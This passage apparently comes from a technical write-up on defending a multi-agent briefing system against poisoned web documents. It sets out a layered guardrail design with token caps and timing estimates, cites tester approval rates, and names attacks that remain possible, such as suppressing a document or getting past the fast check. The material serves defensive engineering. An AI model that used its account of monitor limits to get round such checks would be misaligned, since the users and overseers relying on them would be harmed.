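2. A one-token guardrail checks every message between agents, after a length limit has removed oversized ones. All workers can share this guardrail, because no check can run long.
3. A flagged message goes to a guardrail that reasons in writing, with a cap of 4,000 tokens. Messages that contain outside text use one pool and all other flagged work uses another.
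4. The reader may use at most 8,000 tokens of written reasoning per briefing. All copies of the same document count towards this allowance.
5. If a check reaches its cap, the system holds back that document and doesn't check other copies. The supervisor writes the briefing from the remaining material and names the missing source.
6. The guardrail that approves the supervisor's final actions, such as emailing the briefing, sees the user's request and the proposed action but none of the web documents.

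The next table uses the earlier example, in which the reader's check would take 730 seconds without a cap. Its figures are based on assumed times of 0.1 seconds for a one-token check and five seconds for normal written reasoning.

| Worker | One shared guardrail, no cap | Combined design |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | 730 s | No verdict, document held after 36 s |
| Filings | 725 s | 0.1 s, or about 5 s if flagged |
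| Directors | 720 s | 0.1 s, or about 5 s if flagged |
| Court records | 715 s | 0.1 s, or about 5 s if flagged |

These times hold only if the filings, directors and court-records workers read from sources that the attacker can't alter. If a poisoned document also appeared in the company filings, the filings worker's check would go to the same pool as the reader's and might have to wait.

A person can decide later whether to release the held document, but Anthropic's tests suggest that such decisions should be rare. When 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among routine approval requests, only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of proposed plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. They may reject plans for reasons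 unrelated to safety, but the gap suggests that one decision about a document would get more thought than a long series of small approvals.

This design reduces what an attacker can achieve, but the attacker can still keep a poisoned document out of the briefing, which matters if it contains something the user needed to know. The one-token guardrail will also miss some dangerous messages that a slower one would have caught, so limits on what each worker can do remain important.
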